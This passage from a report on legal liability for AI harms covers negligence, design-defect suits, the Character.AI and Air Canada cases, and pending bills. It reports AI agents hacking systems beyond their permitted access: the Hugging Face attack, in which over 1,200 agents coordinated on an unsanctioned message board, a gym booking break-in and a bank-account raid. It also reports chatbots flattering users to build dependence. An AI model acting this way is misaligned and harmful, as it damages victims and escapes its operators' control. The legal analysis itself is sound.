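Courts can reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, so that developers cannot use ignorance as a defence, but this works only for dangers that somebody already knows how to test for. Ramakrishnan concludes that improving tort law will not be enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work before harm occurs.

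Earlier incidents make it harder for a developer to say it did not know of a danger. In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know they might: "Once we've had a second or third or fourth, we can't say that anymore." Kajunju was discussing whether companies act knowingly under criminal hacking law. The argument is doubtful there, because knowing that agents sometimes break in is different from knowing that one is about to. It is much stronger in negligence, where it is enough that a reasonable company would have recognised the danger.

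OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. From that date, every major developer had reason to check its own agents for similar behaviour. The Medicare breach happened in June, before the announcement, so only earlier evidence, such as the hacking test from May, can show what OpenAI should have known at the time.

### The kind of harm and its exact course

Developers can reply that nobody could have predicted what a particular agent would do. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Anat Lior (2024) divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. She considers alignment failures the hardest for the law. Experts constantly warn about them, yet it is extremely difficult to foresee which one will happen. Whether a court finds such a failure foreseeable therefore depends on how broadly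 it describes the failure.

Lior favours a general description because AI companies know about the problem and sell their systems anyway. If courts held them liable only for harm they could foresee in detail, the companies could use the problem to escape liability altogether. She notes that American law already allows such a description. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a more recent version of the summary that American judges consult, leaves the question to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

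British judges have taken a similar approach to accidents that happened in surprising ways. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords decided it was enough for liability that anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

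A year later, the Court of Appeal was less generous in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker let a cover slip into a vat of very hot liquid. It caused no harm at first, but a minute or two later an unforeseen chemical reaction threw the liquid over another worker. The injured man argued that a splash had been foreseeable. The judges thought an eruption was a different kind of accident, and he lost. It isn't obvious why an eruption differs from a splash more than an explosion differs from a fire.

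A description can also be too general. Lior mentions the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the earth to do it, and takes it as evidence that catastrophic risks from AI are foreseeable. If so general a description were enough, every harm caused by an AI system would be foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing.

A better method is to start with the precaution the developer left out and ask which danger made it necessary. The Restatement does something similar by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. If a developer lets its agent attack any website that blocks it, the danger is that the agent will enter systems it has no right to enter, whether they belong to a bank, a hospital or a gym.

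Axios reports that a man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took somebody else's. No engineer could have predicted which class would be involved, but the break-in is the kind of harm that a restriction on hacking would be meant to prevent. If the booking had startled the gym's receptionist into spilling coffee on herself, her burn would not be that kind of harm.

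### Proving that more care would have helped

Even developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so it is hard for an outsider to show what the developer did wrong. Lior told Axios that courts need not always look inside the "black box". If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone.

Ramakrishnan wants judges to adopt a broader version of this idea, borrowed from the malfunction doctrine in products liability. Under this version, a case would go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved much like someone committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect. In the example of the baker whose agent raided a customer's bank account, the customer would need to prove what the agent did, but not which part of its training was at fault. The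 developer could then present its own evidence of care.

One bad result is weak evidence that an AI developer was careless, weaker than it would be for the makers of most products. If the steering wheel comes off a new car, somebody at the factory has probably made a mistake. But an AI agent that carries out billions of tasks may occasionally do something terrible even if its developer was careful. Still, the developer has the test records and the victim does not, which is a good reason to make the developer produce them.

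A victim who proves carelessness must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. In the invented example, the safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.4% would prevent 60% of disasters, so if one happens without it, the safeguard would probably have prevented it. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance from 1% to 0.6%. It saves $2 million, so leaving it out is negligent. But it would prevent only 40% of disasters, so a victim with only these statistics would always lose, and the developer could save $1 million a year by leaving the safeguard out without ever paying damages.

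Such a claim can still succeed if there is evidence about the particular incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate it, as cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A victim could argue that this much traffic would have set off any working alarm, and would then only have to show that somebody could have stopped the agents in time. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Without such records, the victim may have only the percentages as evidence.

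Sometimes the victim does not know whose model caused the harm. Lior suggests market share liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made it, and by the time the daughters became ill they could not tell which one had supplied it. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer they sued in proportion to its market share. Lior thinks this could suit AI harms that take years to appear, because a few large companies dominate the industry and use similar methods. She adds that it would encourage companies to keep track of their products.

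Courts have been reluctant to apply the rule beyond DES, and it would be hard to extend to AI. One company's DES tablet was as dangerous as another's, but two chatbots can give opposite answers to the same question. A developer with half the market and excellent safeguards might have to pay for harm that a careless rival almost certainly caused. The rule makes more sense where several companies have sold nearly identical copies of the same model.

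### Losses that are not physical

A victim who proves carelessness and causation may still lose if the only harm was financial or emotional, as it was for the customer when the baker's agent took money from their bank account.

Ramakrishnan proposes that a developer's duty of care should extend to economic and emotional harm when its model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This would protect the baker's customer, because a person who did what the agent did would be a thief, but not someone who lost money by following a chatbot's honest but mistaken tax advice.

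The limit is sensible because developers who had to pay for every costly wrong answer might stop their models from answering questions about money or medicine, including those the models usually answer well. But some cases will be close. When Sebastian Heyneman's agent committed him to a sponsorship he could not afford, it acted more like an overconfident assistant than a fraudster, so he would probably have to bear that loss himself.

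### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Some members of Congress do not want to wait for judges to develop these rules. On 30 September 2026, senators held a hearing on rogue agents. Johnson quotes Ohm as saying there that if one replaces "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's summer, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". But no employee intended the break-ins, and Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the current hacking law.

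Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. 葉 explains that it would do so by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.

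Developers would therefore be held to a general standard of reasonable safeguards. The condition about knowledge would exclude very few of them, since any company that builds an advanced agent should know that the agent can hack. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so courts would face the same questions about cost, custom and earlier incidents as in an ordinary negligence claim.

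But a developer that loses a negligence case pays money, whereas Murphy has said executives could go to prison under the bill. "Should have known" is a low threshold for a crime, because it covers people who never noticed a danger as well as those who noticed and ignored it. According to Roll Call, the plans Hawley announced on 29 September would have made AI firms liable for reckless design. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a risk, which would be a fairer test for prison. The lower threshold could still apply to civil claims.

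The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against developers and operators. Victims could probably sue too, as they can under the existing Act. The main gain for a hacked company would be no longer having to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

Bailey doubts that changing the law would necessarily help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies. Hawley answers that AI agents are products and "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" when a recklessly made one shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. Most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, Roll Call reports.

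The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes one Democratic bill, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, which would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they sue an AI developer. President Trump, who has urged Congress to hold back on regulation, could veto either bill.

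## Product design that invites misuse

Courts decide a product liability case by looking at what the company sold, rather than mainly at how carefully it behaved, as they would in a negligence case. If a kettle's lid falls off whenever someone pours too fast, the maker may have to pay for the scald even if its engineers were careful, because some people were bound to pour too fast.

Critics of AI companies extend this reasoning to people who misuse AI on purpose. Their argument runs as follows:

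1. The company could predict that some people would misuse its product in a particular way.
2. The design made that misuse easier, more tempting or more harmful.
3. The company could have chosen a safer design without losing much of what made the product useful.
4. So the company shares the blame for the misuse.

The argument does not cover every dangerous product. A kitchen knife makes stabbing easier, but nobody has designed one that cuts meat and not people.

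### How courts decide that a design is defective

American courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the dangers of the design with its benefits. The injured person usually has to describe a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger.

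Suppose a school buys a homework chatbot and it starts flirting with a 13-year-old. Under the consumer expectations test, the family can argue that no parent would expect this from a homework tool. Under the risk-utility test, they might argue that the company could have trained the student version to refuse romantic role play with little effect on how well it helps with homework.

Consumer expectations are an awkward standard for new technology because people may have no settled idea of how safe an AI agent should be. If enough chatbots give dangerous advice, consumers will come to expect it, and the test will protect them less. California's courts use the test only for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience. For other products, they require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once the victim shows that the design caused the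 injury.

Lawyers usually bring design claims as strict liability claims, but the risk-utility test is close to negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces this similarity to the 1998 *Restatement (Third)* on products liability. A company that weighed the risks sensibly will often win either way.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable danger that is not obvious. Warnings help people who might misuse a product by mistake, but they do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. A notice that an app can produce fake nudes may even attract people who want to make them.

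Courts have long expected manufacturers to plan for some misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that it did not make cars for collisions. A federal appeals court held that collisions were a predictable result of driving, so the company had to take reasonable care to make them less harmful.

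Judges are more reluctant to hold a product's maker liable when the misuse is a crime. In *Ashley County v. Pfizer* (2009), counties in Arkansas sued the makers of cold medicines that criminals were turning into methamphetamine, alleging that the companies knew about this and profited from it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the criminals' own acts came between the sale of the medicine and the counties' costs.

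### A video recorder, a file-sharing program and a speed filter

Copyright law has more developed rules on when the maker of a tool is liable for what its users do. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which people used to copy films from television. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. The majority held that a company could sell copying equipment if it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded a programme to watch it later, which the majority considered lawful.

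In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against two companies that gave away file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the studios' expert found that about 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost in court, and had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. They earned more from advertising as people shared more. The Court held that a company that distributes a tool with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement, but that the lack of a filter would not be enough by itself to prove that aim.

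These rulings do not bind a court deciding who pays for a fraud or a death, but they show why promotion matters. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, as the Betamax did, while an app whose advertisements promise to "undress any girl" promotes misuse, as Grokster did. However, the majority in Sony's case relied on the fact that Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale. An AI company that receives every request has a weaker claim to the same protection.

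*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) shows how a company might be liable for unintentionally encouraging misuse. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three people aged 17 to 20 died in Wisconsin after their car reached 123 miles an hour and later hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. According to the parents, many users believed that Snapchat, which gave out trophies for unspecified achievements, would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour.

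Snap relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally stops courts from treating websites as the publishers of what other people post. The appeals court let the parents' claim continue because it concerned Snap's own design and did not depend on anyone's message. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective. Snap had told users not to use the app while driving, but users are less likely to follow that warning if they think they will win a prize for ignoring it.

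### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging that the app was a defective product.

Character Technologies replied that product liability law covers tangible goods, not software, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in May 2025 and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were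 only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Failing to check users' ages is clearly a matter of design, and a villain's speech in a story is clearly expression. A chatbot telling a lonely boy that it loves him is much harder to classify, because the harm comes through words but the company chose how to train the model and whom to let use it. Conway's reasoning about causes does not settle the matter, because almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot was possible only because of some design choice. A court that took her reasoning literally would leave no room for her exception.

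In Lawfare, the law professor Catherine Sharkey proposes a different approach. She thinks courts should stop relying on whether something is tangible, or a product rather than a service, and ask instead whether a claim serves the purposes of products liability. A developer can study failures across all its users and change the design for everyone, which is one of the usual reasons for making manufacturers pay.

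The Garcia case never reached a jury. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that they also settled four other cases. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, but other judges do not have to follow it, and it decided only that Garcia's allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed.

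### Grok's image tool

The design argument is easier to make about Grok's sexualised images than about most chatbot conversations. Ashley St. Clair's lawyers blamed deliberate design choices for the images of her and said Grok was not a reasonably safe product. To win under the risk-utility test, someone in her position would have to describe a safer version, and could point to xAI's own changes. In mid-January 2026, after governments had begun to investigate, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes.

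In federal courts, a victim generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. But if xAI claimed that such a restriction had been impossible, the victim could use its announcement of the restriction to show otherwise. Losing the ability to undress strangers in images would have mattered to few honest users.

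There is also some evidence that xAI promoted the misuse. Grok's image and video generator launched in 2025 with a "spicy" setting for sexual content, and Musk joked about the bikini trend by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini. But sexual images of imaginary adults are usually legal, and joking about oneself is very different from inviting people to humiliate others. This is stronger evidence that xAI could have predicted the misuse than that xAI wanted it.

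The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle to these claims, because product liability, like negligence, mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Most people shown in the Grok images may do better with claims about privacy or the use of their likeness.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. It challenges ChatGPT's design under both tests for defective design. It argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and that OpenAI could have used a safer design.

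The consumer expectations claim looks stronger, partly because OpenAI had told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida's courts still accept the consumer expectations test, so the state may not need to prove that a better design existed. That would help its case, because the alternatives it proposes are vague. One is a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" the complaint describes. Another is for OpenAI to listen to its own scientists and keep its safety teams, which might have led to a better product but is a management practice rather than a design.

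The complaint also cites OpenAI's warnings that AI could cause human extinction as evidence that ChatGPT's risks outweigh its benefits. But those warnings are about more powerful future systems, so they are weak evidence of whether the chatbot that teenagers were using had a defect.

In its warning claim, Florida argues that OpenAI had to warn people about dangers even when they used ChatGPT for unintended purposes. Such a warning could matter to a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT, but it is harder to see how one would have stopped the gunman at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility for that attack and says ChatGPT only provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

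In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). That request goes far beyond fixing a defect in one product.

The eight states that sued on 14 October rely mainly on consumer protection laws. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states' main charge is deception, since OpenAI allegedly made unfounded safety claims. A deception claim can succeed without proof that a design was defective. The states also complain about design, including safeguards that are easy to get around. They argue that OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep people talking and make them dependent. Iowa added a separate claim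 about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, though no system could be perfect. It also reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

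OpenAI is right that perfection is the wrong standard, because neither test requires a product that nobody can misuse. The teen version may still cause OpenAI trouble, because it suggests that a chatbot with more protection for teenagers was possible. The states will want to know why OpenAI did not release one earlier.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill to settle some of these questions nationally. It would define AI systems as products, ending the argument over whether software counts as one. A "design" would include unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in a system, so a developer could not escape a claim by saying that it had never programmed them.

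A victim making a design claim would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. They would also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". A separate provision would make developers strictly liable for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if they took all possible care. It expressly covers products that people misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way. The bill is unclear on whether a victim relying on this provision must also prove an alternative design, and many lawsuits could depend on the answer.

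Developers would have to give reasonable warnings about risks they knew of or should have foreseen, but not about risks that are open and obvious to an ordinary user. A court would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18. For example, an adult might be expected to know that a chatbot playing a lover does not love anyone, but a company would need evidence that this was obvious to a 14-year-old.

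Under the bill, people who intentionally misuse an AI system can also be liable as if they had developed it. This applies to any "deployer", which the bill uses to mean anyone who uses or operates a system, including private individuals. The bill does not say that their misuse clears the developer of liability. Victims could claim for financial loss, damage to their reputation and emotional distress, which would help many of the people in Grok's images. Companies could not use their terms of service to take away victims' rights under the bill.

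Congress has not passed Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Developers could fairly object that they cannot redesign a product they released two years ago.

### The European directive

The European Union's new directive on liability for defective products, Directive 2024/2853, came into force in December 2024, but it applies only to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The old directive, from 1985, continues to govern earlier products.

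The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Information does not count as a product, so a publisher is not liable under the directive for a mistake in an e-book. This distinction resembles the one Conway drew between an app's design and its expression, and it will be difficult to apply to a chatbot, which is software whose output is mostly information.

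A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under the directive's introductory text, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, which hardly describes fraud but does include a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.

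Under a separate rule, a third party's act does not reduce a company's liability to the victim if the act and a defect together caused the damage. Suppose a criminal uses a security flaw to take over a smart boiler and burns down a family's house. If the flaw was a defect, the manufacturer would owe the family the whole loss, including the criminal's share. Victims must still prove a defect, so the rule would not make a developer pay for every scam letter its chatbot helped to write.

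The directive makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Injury includes psychological harm that a doctor would recognise, so a woman who saw fake nudes of herself might qualify if she developed depression, but would not if she was humiliated without becoming ill.

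### Whether a mass product must withstand misuse

In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argues that makers should usually pay for misuse of their products without anyone having to prove a defect. He begins with a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed, and blaming them didn't help. The mistakes stopped after someone put a small rubber wheel on one of the levers.

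Wentworth applies the same thinking to deliberate misuse. Some people will misuse any widely used product, however severely the law punishes them. Each user could easily behave well, but nobody can make all of them do so. He concludes that only the manufacturer can realistically reduce the total amount of misuse, by changing the product. He thinks liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, so he would put it on the manufacturer.

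Wentworth expects useful products to survive even if companies have to pay for the harm they cause. A steam railway that has to pay for the crops its sparks burn can try to prevent fires or raise its fares. It will close only if the fires cost more than the trains are worth. Likewise, an AI company that had to pay for the harm from deepfakes could charge more, license celebrities' faces and cut off the worst users. Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they could make a company abandon a risk worth taking.

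His main historical example is workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. He says employers then installed safety devices and accidents fell sharply. But he also mentions that the system excludes willful misconduct, so the example is good evidence for making companies pay when people are inattentive but weak evidence for making them pay when customers set out to commit fraud.

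A commenter on the essay argued that a design change can permanently prevent a common mistake, as the rubber wheel did, but a malicious user will look for a way around each new safeguard. Wentworth responded that the manufacturer could pay the victim first and then sue the wrongdoer. This would matter most when the wrongdoer had caused far more damage than they could ever pay for. He gave the example of a mass shooting, where he thought gun sellers should cover what the shooter could not pay.

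Another commenter thought victims could often prevent harm more easily, since locking up an heirloom is cheaper than inventing a backpack that cannot carry stolen ones. This is sometimes true of AI. A bank that delays unusual transfers may stop more fraud than a chatbot that refuses to write suspicious letters. But a woman can do little to stop a stranger altering her photograph, so the case for making the image tool's owner pay is much stronger.

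Wentworth's argument is therefore most convincing as a reason to look for the party that can prevent a particular kind of misuse, but he assumes too quickly that this will usually be the manufacturer. Criminal penalties also reduce misuse across a population, though they never eliminate it. And a company that gives its model away cannot raise the price to cover claims against it.

### What safer designs cost honest users

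Wentworth was replying partly to a reader who feared that making Adobe liable for fake driving licences made with Photoshop would ruin the program. He expected only that Photoshop would become slightly more expensive and gain a feature that recognises licences. Adobe has built a similar feature for banknotes. Since 2003 it has kept users from opening scans of many notes in Photoshop, and few users have suffered much as a result.

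Banknotes are easy to recognise because they all look alike, but it is hard to tell from a question about poison whether the person asking plans to harm someone. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million such questions, and 100 come from someone planning harm. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and refuse nearly 20,000 honest ones. Some of the 95 people would then find the answer elsewhere.

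That filter might still be worth using against a rare and terrible danger, such as a biological weapon, but it would not be worth using to block information found in any pharmacy textbook. The same error rate would matter less in an image tool that refused to undress real people, because there are few good reasons to ask for that. Whether a safeguard is reasonable therefore depends on which requests it would block.

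No single version of a general-purpose tool suits everyone. A chatbot that is safe for a 14-year-old would frustrate a cancer specialist. Companies can offer separate versions, as OpenAI did for teenagers, but they then need to know who is using each one. Checking identity documents or guessing ages from conversations would give them even more private information about their customers.

Small changes can also have unexpected effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI can use this to argue that a victim's proposed alternative design might have created new dangers. Its critics can answer that the company could reverse a bad design quickly once it wanted to.

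### Chatbot output as speech

American companies can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the Garcia case, Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led minors to kill themselves. It added that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out both arguments.

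Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it, according to the Free Speech Center. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued that she had departed from a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE has a point, because a reader can learn from a paragraph even if no person wrote it. A government that could punish any chatbot answer it disliked would also have a good deal of control over what people read.

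Courts have protected publishers because of similar worries. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. If courts treat a chatbot like the encyclopedia, many claims about bad answers will fail, however dangerous the answers were.

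The comparison is weaker for design features unrelated to a particular message. A court could require an age check or a way to report abuse without deciding what a chatbot may say about suicide. The speech defence also gives little protection to sexual images of real children, which are illegal whoever makes them.

Even a book can lose First Amendment protection if its publisher intends to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), murder victims' families sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher accepted, for the purposes of the argument, that it had intended to assist criminals, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. Intent was decisive, as in *Grokster*, and no comparable evidence of it has emerged against the large chatbot companies.

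The families of people killed at Florida State University will probably have to win without showing that ChatGPT's design invited misuse. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports one widow's response to OpenAI's First Amendment defence. The defence is strong if ChatGPT only repeated facts the gunman could have found in a library. It would be much weaker if he had made his plan clear and ChatGPT had kept helping him. OpenAI's case would then differ from that of a mushroom guide's publisher, who never learns what a particular reader intends to do.

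## Businesses that deploy AI, and the employees who operate it

When a garden centre's chatbot gives bad advice, the customer complains to the garden centre, not to the company that trained the model. The law usually holds the garden centre responsible too. The garden centre decided what the chatbot was for, gave it access to product information and customers, and keeps the profit from any sales. The customer did not choose the garden centre's suppliers and probably does not know who they are.

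Schneier reaches the same conclusion by comparing software with staff. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and a company whose representative signs a contract must honour the contract. If using AI excused the same mistakes, a company could save money and escape liability by replacing its writers or doctors with software.

This is a good argument about what the law should be, but vicarious liability does not automatically extend from employees to software. Courts have mostly held businesses responsible on other grounds, which vary by case.

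### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page saying the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for flights there and back, then applied for the discount. Air Canada refused it, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

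In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused the airline for what its human staff said. The tribunal member wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and many accounts wrongly attribute those words to the airline. The member called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

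Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal member saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check the two against each other. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a suitable clause would have protected it.

Moffatt won C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, but negligent misrepresentation is one of the main exceptions, so it suits many complaints about chatbots. However, the claim requires carelessness, and Air Canada had offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. A company with good test records might have a stronger defence. The tribunal's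 decision also does not bind other courts.

In May 2026 a German appeal court in Hamm ruled on a case in which a clinic's chatbot had invented professional credentials for the clinic's directors. According to Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?*, the court treated the chatbot as part of the clinic's business organisation, so its false statements were the clinic's own, even if nothing was wrong with the code or the training data.

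### Google's search summaries

The German ruling on Google's AI summaries, which newspapers reported in June 2026, dates from 28 May. Two publishing companies in Munich had found that a search for their name together with the German word for a scam produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious practices, including luring customers into subscriptions. Google suggested that search to people who typed in the name. Its software had mixed up the publishers with other companies.

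Google's main defence, according to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (2026), was that it ran a search engine and only displayed other people's information. German courts had long held search engines liable only after somebody notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the judges refused to extend that protection to Google's AI summaries because they used their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The publishers also had nobody else to sue over those claims, because the owners of the linked websites had never made them.

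The judges rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers themselves, partly because a summary would be much less useful if people had to follow every link. A company that advertises a feature as a way to save reading can hardly blame users for relying on it without checking the sources.

Google also said that the offending text had since disappeared. The judges thought it could come back, and Google had not made a binding promise to prevent that. They ordered the company not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two points, one of them about a statement that appeared in neither summary.

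The ruling gives the publishers an injunction but no damages. German courts can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding them at fault, but damages generally require intent or negligence. The decision is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

The judges relied partly on Google's sole control over its algorithms. A garden centre renting a chatbot would not have sole control, so the Hamm decision is a better guide for that kind of business.

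### Workday and its customers

Many employers use software from the American company Workday to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, although it had never been his prospective employer.

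In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that employment discrimination laws do not cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence at an early stage of the case. The federal laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers had handed applicant screening over to Workday, it could be liable as their agent, whether it used people or software.

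Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly programs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. It seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as an agent.

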